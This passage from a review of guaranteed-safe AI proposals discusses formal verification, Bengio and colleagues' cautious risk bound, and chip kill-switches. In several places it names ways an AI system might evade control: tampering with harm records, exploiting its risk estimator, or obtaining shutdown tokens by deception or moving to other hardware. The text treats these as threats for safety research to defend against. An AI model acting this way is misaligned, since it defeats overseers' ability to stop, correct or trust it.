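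People are especially hard to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model should allow a range of possible behaviour for each person, and that the proof should cover all of it. Cleaveland and colleagues did something similar for aircraft by allowing for the worst manoeuvre the other pilot could make. This works when some action is safe whatever the other person does. A chatbot may have no such action except silence, because, as Dickson notes, even a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

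The specification can fail too. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a capable system optimizes against it. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits. He also reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. Like the similar result for ReLU networks, this applies only to the worst case.

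### Can explicit software replace learning?

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that language models are too large for current verifiers and that proofs about networks often ignore rounding. Both are strong objections to verifying a language model directly, but they are weaker against these two proposals, which can check a network's outputs or replace the network with ordinary code.

Hatfield-Dodds doesn't expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some risky learned systems would remain in use even if other networks were replaced. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that an AI system might need human-level general intelligence before it could turn all its own skills into code, by which point it might be too late. They propose instead that a second AI system examine the first one's network and extract the code. Proofs based on a network's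 internals have so far covered only small networks, so it is unclear whether this would work for a large model.

Some people would avoid the problem by using AI only to build verified tools, not to act on its own. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable because a user can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and carries that action out.

### Limiting the probability of harm

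*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes calculating a cautious upper bound on the risk of each action. The method considers a set of theories of the world and assumes that one is right, without knowing which. Using the highest risk predicted by any theory would never underestimate the true risk, but it would also block many harmless actions. The method therefore ignores theories that the data have made sufficiently implausible.

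For example, suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Risk of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 1% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is 0.78%. A rule that allows risks of up to 1% would therefore permit the action, even though the risk is 60% if theory C is right.

Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. Their estimate is the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. If α is 5%, theory C drops out because its probability of 1% is less than 5% of the total, and the estimated risk is 1%. If α is 0.5%, theory C stays and the estimated risk is 60%.

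They prove that the true theory will always remain on the list, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ × P,

where P is the probability that the true theory had before any data arrived. The proof relies on the fact that data rarely count heavily against the truth. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ × P is at most δ. As long as it stays above that level, it is larger than α, so the theory stays on the list.

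This guarantee doesn't require the data to come from a fixed distribution, which is a major advantage over test records. But the true theory has to be among the candidates from the start, as with the learners that make only finitely many mistakes. Users also have to assume a minimum value for P. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 99% confidence requires α to be below about 1 in 100,000. If the true theory started with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, α would have to be below about 10⁻³², and the system would have to account for extremely implausible dangers.

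Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a simulated game with 1,024 possible settings. An agent chose among ten actions up to 25 times, and the game exploded if a reward was too high, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. When α was close to 0, the method blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but also most rewards. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1, and at values in between, the method did about as well as simple averaging.

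The risk limit for each action also has to be much lower than the acceptable total risk. Even when given the true theory, a guard that accepted a 10% risk per action allowed many explosions, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one. Keeping the total risk over 25 actions to 1% would require a limit of about 0.04% per action.

The method could help with the difficult problem that an AI system might learn to prevent records of harm instead of harm itself. Theories based on either goal fit the data equally well until the recording fails, so both will probably stay on the list if α is small enough. The system would then have a reason not to tamper with the records even once, provided the true theory counts tampering as harmful.

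For realistic problems, nobody can calculate all these probabilities exactly. Bengio and colleagues expect neural networks to estimate them and ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the estimator's mistakes. The trusted base would then include a learned system.

### What supporters are verifying now

Tegmark and Omohundro recommended in 2023 starting with properties that are easy to specify, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. Recent projects have followed this advice. In *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, Tegmark (2026) describes his foundation's project to verify Signal. It divides the work between people, AI agents and Lean, much as Google DeepMind's later project did. The foundation plans to verify the protocols and the individual functions separately, then connect the two. The foundation's tools list every gap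 and unproved assumption, so users can see what they still have to trust.

Dalrymple helped write the guaranteed safe AI proposal while working at ARIA, the agency that now funds the Keystone project. Donaldson, one of Keystone's leaders, thinks the best models of late 2025 are a sharp improvement over earlier ones at formal proof. With the models' help, he quickly completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before.

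This progress supports Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would take over much of the work of proving things. It doesn't refute Dickson, who also expected AI to help with proofs but doubted it would soon provide the necessary models and measurements. Signal and Keystone need neither a model of the human body nor a general definition of harm. Their supporters may hope to reach those harder targets later.

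### What the two sides still dispute

Both sides want to verify important software and describe formal verification as one of several safety methods to be used together. They disagree about how much of the danger from advanced AI verification would remove.

Tegmark and Omohundro think people could control even an AI system that nobody understands by proving narrow properties of its hardware. For instance, a chip could run only while it receives short-lived digital tokens, so a regulator could stop it by withholding them. "The chip stops when the tokens stop" is much easier to specify than "the AI system does no harm". But this works only if someone notices the danger in time and the AI system can't obtain tokens by deception or run on other hardware. They therefore want all sufficiently powerful chips worldwide to be required to have such controls, which would take political agreement as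 well as proofs.

The other main dispute is about timing. Dickson points out that human experts have already spent millions of hours on the relevant science, so he doubts that AI systems of human ability would soon make the missing models possible. If only a superintelligent system could build them, they would come too late to make the first such system safe. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a weaker AI system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it can find proofs without learning much about the outside world. Such a system could safely supply a verifier, but it would know too little to build the world model.
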